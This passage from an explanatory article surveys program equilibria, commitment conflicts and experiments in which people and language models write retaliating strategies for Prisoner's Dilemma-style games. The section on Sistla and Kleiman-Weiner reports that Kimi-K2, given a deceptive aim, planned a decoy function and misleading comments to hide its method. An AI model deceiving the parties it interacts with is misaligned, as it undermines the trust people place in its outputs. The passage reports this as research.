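    if their device is the agreed one:
        disclose my information to them
    else:
        disclose nothing to them
if all devices are the agreed ones:
    play my part of the agreement, given everyone's information
else:
    punish the player whose device differs
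```

The proposer's device learns the responder's strength and weak point only if it is the agreed device, which divides the territory without attacking. The responder can't exaggerate its strength, because players in this model can withhold information but can't fake it.

With these devices, every feasible payoff that gives each player at least the minimum is an equilibrium payoff, whether or not it is incentive compatible. The proof resembles Tennenholtz's. If one player submits a different device, the others still share their information with each other, so they can coordinate the harshest punishment. They tell nothing to the deviator, who has to respond without knowing what they know. By definition, the deviator then gets no more than the minimum, and the agreement gives at least that much. The punishers don't need to know the deviator's private information.

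Withholding information from the deviator is essential. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the contracts of Peters and Szentes can also disclose private information, but do so unconditionally. A deviator can then use the information against the player trying to punish them, so these contracts can sustain fewer outcomes.

Conditional disclosure allows equilibria with peaceful agreements, where the threat of war is never carried out, but it doesn't rule out worse equilibria. The devices recognise each other by identity, as CliqueBots do, so they would punish a different device that behaved in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a version with programs that simulate each other, based on the ε-grounded program. In that version a player might still gain by deviating, but only by a very small amount.

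### Demands that collide

Everything so far assumes that players are right about what the others will submit, or at least about the probabilities. If they are wrong, threats can fail even when every program can read the others' source code. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot; otherwise both get 0. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each of them.

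Each player could submit a stubborn program, which always chooses its owner's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which yields to the stubborn program and otherwise chooses its owner's favourite. The flexible program looks attractive because it gets its owner's favourite slot against a program that yields and avoids a clash with one that doesn't.

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit the flexible program with probability b and the stubborn one otherwise. Player 1 then gets 3b on average by being stubborn and 1 − b by being flexible, since two flexible programs both insist and fail to meet. Always choosing slot 2 guarantees 1. Being stubborn is therefore best if b is more than 1/3.

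If both players reason this way, both submit stubborn programs. One assistant chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and each player gets 0. Each player did the best they could given their beliefs, so this is a subjective equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player would have yielded if they had known the other's program. Programs that renegotiate could move the meeting to slot 3, which gives each player 1.

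Players with correct beliefs can also make incompatible demands if their commitments might fail. Vincent Crawford showed this in 1982 for two parties who can each try to commit to a bargaining position. As Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) summarise the result in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, if each attempt is unlikely enough to succeed, both parties make aggressive demands in the only equilibrium, and sometimes both attempts succeed, so neither party can back down.

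A simplified version shows why. Two players are dividing $100, and each can demand half of it or all of it. Each demand holds with probability 0.4. If the demands that hold are incompatible, both players get nothing. If only one holds, that player gets what they demanded and the other gets the rest. If neither holds, they split the money equally. Player 1's average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 demands half | Player 2 demands all |
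|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands half | $50 | $30 |
| Player 1 demands all | $54 | $42 |

Each player does better by demanding everything, whatever the other does, because the other's demand will probably fail. Both therefore demand everything and average $42 each, but in 16% of cases they get nothing. If demands held with a probability above 1/2, demanding half each would also be an equilibrium, because demanding more would conflict with the other player's demand too often. With fully binding programs, two players who expect an equal split have no reason to ask for more.

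Miettinen and Vanberg extend the analysis to three or more players who bargain over several rounds. If an agreement needs every player's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which aggressive commitments cause costly delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of players grows. If an agreement can go ahead without one player's consent, the delay disappears in every equilibrium they consider. A player who commits to an extreme demand is then likely to be left out of the deal, so the players compete to be included.

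## Do programs written by people and language models retaliate?

Theorists wrote nearly all the programs discussed so far, usually to prove a claim. Hobbyists and language models have also written programs for such games. A few studies give some idea of how many of these programs could retaliate, what triggered them, how often they punished and whether punishing benefited them.

### A tournament with visible source code

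*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports on a contest among LessWrong readers. The 21 entrants wrote programs in Scheme. Each program played one round against each of the others, and had ten seconds to read or run its opponent's source code. If both programs defected, each got 1 point. The program with the highest total won.

At least seven entries ignored the other program, so they could not retaliate. Three of these always cooperated and four chose at random. Three of the random programs took the first three places, with 39, 38 and 36 points. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) takes this as a sign that the attempts to analyse code failed badly.

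But a single run with so many random moves depends heavily on luck. A reader reran the tournament 100 times, and two programs that respond to the other's code came out ahead:

| Entrant | What the program does | First run | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperates with CooperateBot; against anything else, waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Copies the other's simulated move if the other passes a check on how it reproduces source code; otherwise defects | 34 | 36.2 |
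| Margaret Sy | Defects at random, about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Two entrants | Toss a fair coin | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| HonoreDB | Defects if the other twice cooperates with a disguised DefectBot; otherwise copies its simulated move | 23 | 26.4 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperate | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.1 each |

The two best programs were also among the most punitive. In the original run, selbram's program defected in all 20 of its games, and Quinn's defected in 17, cooperating only with the three CooperateBots. selbram had intended the check for programs that didn't simulate their opponents properly, and had expected much more mutual cooperation.

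Quinn's program punishes everyone except CooperateBot, which is almost the reverse of PrudentBot's trigger. It probably did well because several entries ran their opponent against CooperateBot and copied the result. Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot in that test and then defected against the entries that ran it. The nine-second delay made any program that simulated it twice run out of time and score 0. Quinn expected those opponents to defect anyway and wanted to lower their scores. Lowering opponents' scores makes sense in a contest with one winner, but not in an ordinary program game, where players care only about their own payoffs.

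Many of the other triggers didn't work. All but two of the programs that cooperated with selbram's would always have cooperated with a plain constant defector. One of the two was a random program. The other was HonoreDB's, which had a second-order trigger like PrudentBot's, but selbram's program got past it. Another entrant, nshepperd, considered punishing programs that cooperate with DefectBot, but dropped the clause because it would also have exploited CooperateBot, and nshepperd feared that other programs would punish that. The finished program crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. The last-placed entry searched its opponent's source code for words such as "quine" and "eval", and cooperated with a constant defector because it found none.

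One entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues copied some of their programs from this tournament, and a program in their collection called DBot has the same two faults.

Retaliating therefore helped programs here mainly because defecting helped them. A threat deters other owners only if they expect it when they write their programs, and at least one of the three entrants who submitted CooperateBot guessed from the public discussion that other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot even if they failed to cooperate with one another.

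### Language models in repeated games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They gave twelve models 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when random text replaced every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that randomise.

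That would be accurate enough for a trigger. Suppose a program missed 12% of defectors and mistook 12% of cooperators for defectors. By the earlier rule for triggers that make mistakes, it could deter defection in a single round by defecting with a probability of about 0.44 when triggered.

The main experiment tested one model, Kimi-K2, on two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they reach, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage the model wrote a program for each side, and the two programs played the game with each other's current source code as input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, the model received the other side's previous program and the full record of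 play.

A program could therefore retaliate in response to the other program's code or earlier moves, or the model could retaliate by writing a harsher program for the next stage. Only retaliation in response to code can work as a threat in a one-round program game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where that helped. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs. The category closest to retaliation was the "counter measure", a defence against something in the opponent's previous program. Programs written with the cooperative aim had the most counter measures. Those written with the deceptive aim tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints often. Those written only to maximise payoff mixed attack and defence.

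These differences partly reflect the instructions. The cooperative and payoff-maximising prompts included an instruction to defend the model's score, but the deceptive prompt didn't. The experiment therefore shows that the model can write defences when asked to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A counter measure also needn't be a punishment, since it could be getting to a coin first.

The programs soon stopped relying on each other's code for their triggers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that programs used the other's source code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model switched from analysing code to writing short programs resembling tit-for-tat. It still reacted to its opponent by rewriting its own program and responding to past moves, since only 9.9% of the programs after the first stage showed no link to the other side's previous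 program.

One program from the Coin Game predicts the opponent's reply to each possible step, works out the resulting score, and takes the best step. It receives the opponent's current source code but never uses it. The language model that wrote the program had already read the previous version of the opponent's code and built the opponent's rule into the program, so the program can't punish a change in that code. The model's plan also included a decoy function and misleading comments to disguise the method, but the finished program contains neither.

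Programs of all three types generally earned the most against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited the cooperative programs only moderately, and deception gave little advantage over opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which aims would last using replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which types that earn more than the average become more common and types that earn less become rarer. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable. The cooperative population may have been stable because of retaliation in later rounds, so this result is little evidence about threats triggered by source code.

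A smaller experiment used programs more like CliqueBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. In ten runs of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. CliqueBots written separately would almost certainly have defected throughout.

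However, the programs played only against others written to the same instructions, so it is unknown how they would treat a defector. The prompt suggested assuming that very short code is a simple strategy and perhaps cooperating with it. A program that followed this advice might cooperate with DefectBot, which needs only one line of code.

### Writing a reply to a known program

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also had language models read an opponent's program and write the best program they could in reply. The model revises its program using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. The players then take turns replying to each other. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several coordination games and a task in which players gather food together on a grid.

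Retaliation has little use in these games, because the players mostly gain by matching or helping each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears only in a theoretical appendix.

The method also gives a model little reason to write threats. A retaliation clause works by influencing which program the other player chooses, but here the other program is fixed while the model writes its reply. A best reply therefore needs a retaliation clause only if the opponent's program requires one, as CliqueBot does. Against DupocBot, for example, a plain CooperateBot earns 2, as much as any program can, even though the other player's best reply to CooperateBot on the next turn is to defect.

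In other experiments, programs cannot read each other's code. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), three language models each wrote 1,024 strategies per game, 512 with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one. The strategies receive only the history of play, as in Axelrod's tournaments, so they can retaliate only for moves already made.

### Nine strategies in plain English

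Glass replaced programs with short documents in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, reads the other's document and either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides which of these the dictator's strategy implies. Each pair plays twice, so that each player is the dictator once.

The two decisions form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Glass's scoring, each extra unit of money is worth less than the last, so with a sum of 60, sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 points and raises the other player's by 3.43. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The table shows the decisions from Glass's main tournament, with the total scores they produce under both sets of payoffs. Each strategy also plays a copy of itself.

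| Strategy | Shares with | Takes from | Glass's payoffs | Payoffs used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those that would share with it | 1 of 9 | 59.1 | 16 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators that aren't too generous | 6 of 9 | 59.0 | 18 |
| Chivalry | those that would share with an unconditional sharer | 4 of 9 | 57.7 | 16 |
| Conditional cooperator | those that reciprocate | 2 of 9 | 56.3 | 14 |
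| Anti-exploiter | those that seem cooperative or kind | 1 of 9 | 55.6 | 13 |
| Universalizability | those whose copies would cooperate with each other | 1 of 9 | 55.6 | 13 |
| Intelligence | those whose decisions depend on the other player | 2 of 9 | 52.9 | 11 |
| Generous | everyone | 0 of 9 | 48.1 | 6 |
| Selfish | no one | 9 of 9 | 40.4 | 3 |

Seven of the nine strategies can retaliate, and all seven score higher than the two that can't. They retaliated in 17 of 63 decisions. Only seven of those were against Selfish, the one strategy that takes from everybody. The other ten were against strategies that share with at least some others, including three against Generous.

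Mirror, which punishes only Selfish, narrowly wins under Glass's payoffs, but the coalition strategy wins under the payoffs used here. The coalition strategy takes from six of the nine strategies, so it avoids the loss from sharing with them. Avoiding that loss matters more here, where it is a third of the benefit, than under Glass's payoffs, where it is a fifth.

The two second-order strategies, the coalition and Chivalry, punish each other. The coalition takes from Generous, and Chivalry takes from any program that would do that. This includes the conditional cooperator, which, with the payoffs used here, gains 1 point by taking from Generous but loses the 3 points it would have got from Chivalry. More generally, Glass shows that a program gains overall from exploiting unconditional sharers only if there are enough of them per protector, which with these payoffs means more than three.

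Interpreting documents by their meaning avoids CliqueBot's problem with extra spaces, but what triggers retaliation can still depend on wording. In the tournament, Mirror, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability make identical decisions when they are the dictator, sharing with everyone except Selfish. Yet the coalition shares with Mirror and takes from the other two, so the difference must come from how the language model read the documents.

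### What would count as a test of deterrence?

None of these studies measures whether a retaliation clause changes what other players submit. That would require two groups of authors to write programs for a single round, with only one group expecting to face retaliation. The studies also don't systematically test how each program would respond to opponents it doesn't normally meet. An experimenter could find clauses that never take effect in ordinary play by running every program against a copy of itself, a harmlessly edited copy, an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector.

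It is also hard to tell whether a defection is retaliation or greed, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and Glass's game, punishing another player usually earns the punisher points too. Nobody has yet tested whether language models would submit a threat that would leave them worse off if they carried it out, like the incumbent's price war.

### Populations of programs

With formal programs, researchers can work out every response in advance. Duclaux and colleagues did this for their eight programs and then applied replicator dynamics. If xᵢ is the share of program i in the population, it changes at the rate

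xᵢ × (average payoff of program i − average payoff of the population).

All 1,000 populations, each started with a random mixture of the eight programs, reached full cooperation. DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that the other program cooperates, survived in all of them. CooperateBot usually survived too, as did TitForTatBot, which runs the other program against CooperateBot and copies the result.

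| Programs remaining | Populations |
|---|---|
| DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| DupocBot and CooperateBot | 7 |

Once only these three programs are left, everyone cooperates and nobody is punished. DupocBot's final share ranged from about 15% to 100%, always above the 1/9 (about 11%) that a fully cooperative equilibrium requires. With any less, DefectBot or OBot would earn more than everyone else. TitForTatBot also retaliates, but it can't replace DupocBot because it only tests whether a program cooperates with CooperateBot, and OBot does.

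How reliably cooperation emerges depends on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot to the original eight, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and in 23 populations every member was still defecting when the simulation ended. DupocTrollBot helps defectors because it cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot. Adding two more programs, including CIMCIC, brought the share of populations reaching full cooperation back to 100%. The results for the original eight assume that DupocBot doesn't find certain proofs whose length is unknown. If it does find them, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

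The failures are understandable, because a rare retaliator spreads very slowly among defectors. In a population of DefectBots and OBots, DupocBot earns points only when it meets a copy of itself. If its share of the population is r, it averages 2r points and everyone else gets 0. Its share grows at a rate of about 2r², so from a starting share of r it takes roughly 1/(2r) units of time to become common. Starting from one in a billion, that is about 500 million units, and the simulations ran for a billion.

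Cooperation also depends on how much programs know about each other. When programs had only partial information about each other's behaviour, every population reached full cooperation once transparency was high enough for a fully cooperative equilibrium to exist. Below that level, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, DupocBot, CupodBot, EBot and TitForTatBot kept replacing one another, and both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time.

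### Why unused retaliation can disappear

Natural selection in this model favours retaliation only while the population contains defectors. Suppose defectors make up a share d of the population and all other programs cooperate with one another. CooperateBot earns 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, and DupocBot earns 2(1 − d), or 2 − 2d. DupocBot therefore earns d more than CooperateBot.

From then on, the three programs' shares stay constant under the replicator equation. They would be less steady in a real population, where newcomers might copy a CooperateBot as readily as a DupocBot, and chance alone could make DupocBots rare. A penalty for searching for proofs would speed up this decline. If the penalty were 0.01 points a game, DupocBot's share would fall relative to CooperateBot's whenever defectors made up less than 1% of the population.

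The population would eventually become vulnerable to defectors. If CooperateBots reached 80% of the population, a newly arrived DefectBot would average 2.4 points, compared with about 2 for everyone else. Defectors would then multiply, and retaliation would become an advantage again.

Glass describes the same weakness in plain-language strategies. When the only strategies are Mirror, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous, they all share with one another, so Generous earns as much as the three that can retaliate, and nothing stops it from spreading. Adding the coalition strategy gives Mirror an advantage over Generous, because the coalition strategy shares with Mirror and takes from Generous. But it also takes from Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, even though both can retaliate.

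Among formal programs, PrudentBot might do this job, since it cooperates with programs that retaliate and defects against CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues have now built a version with a limit on proof length, which settles whether one exists. Whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same unsolved problem about proof length that affects CupodTrollBot. If the necessary proofs don't fit within the limit, it defects against both, and so would punish programs it was supposed to protect.
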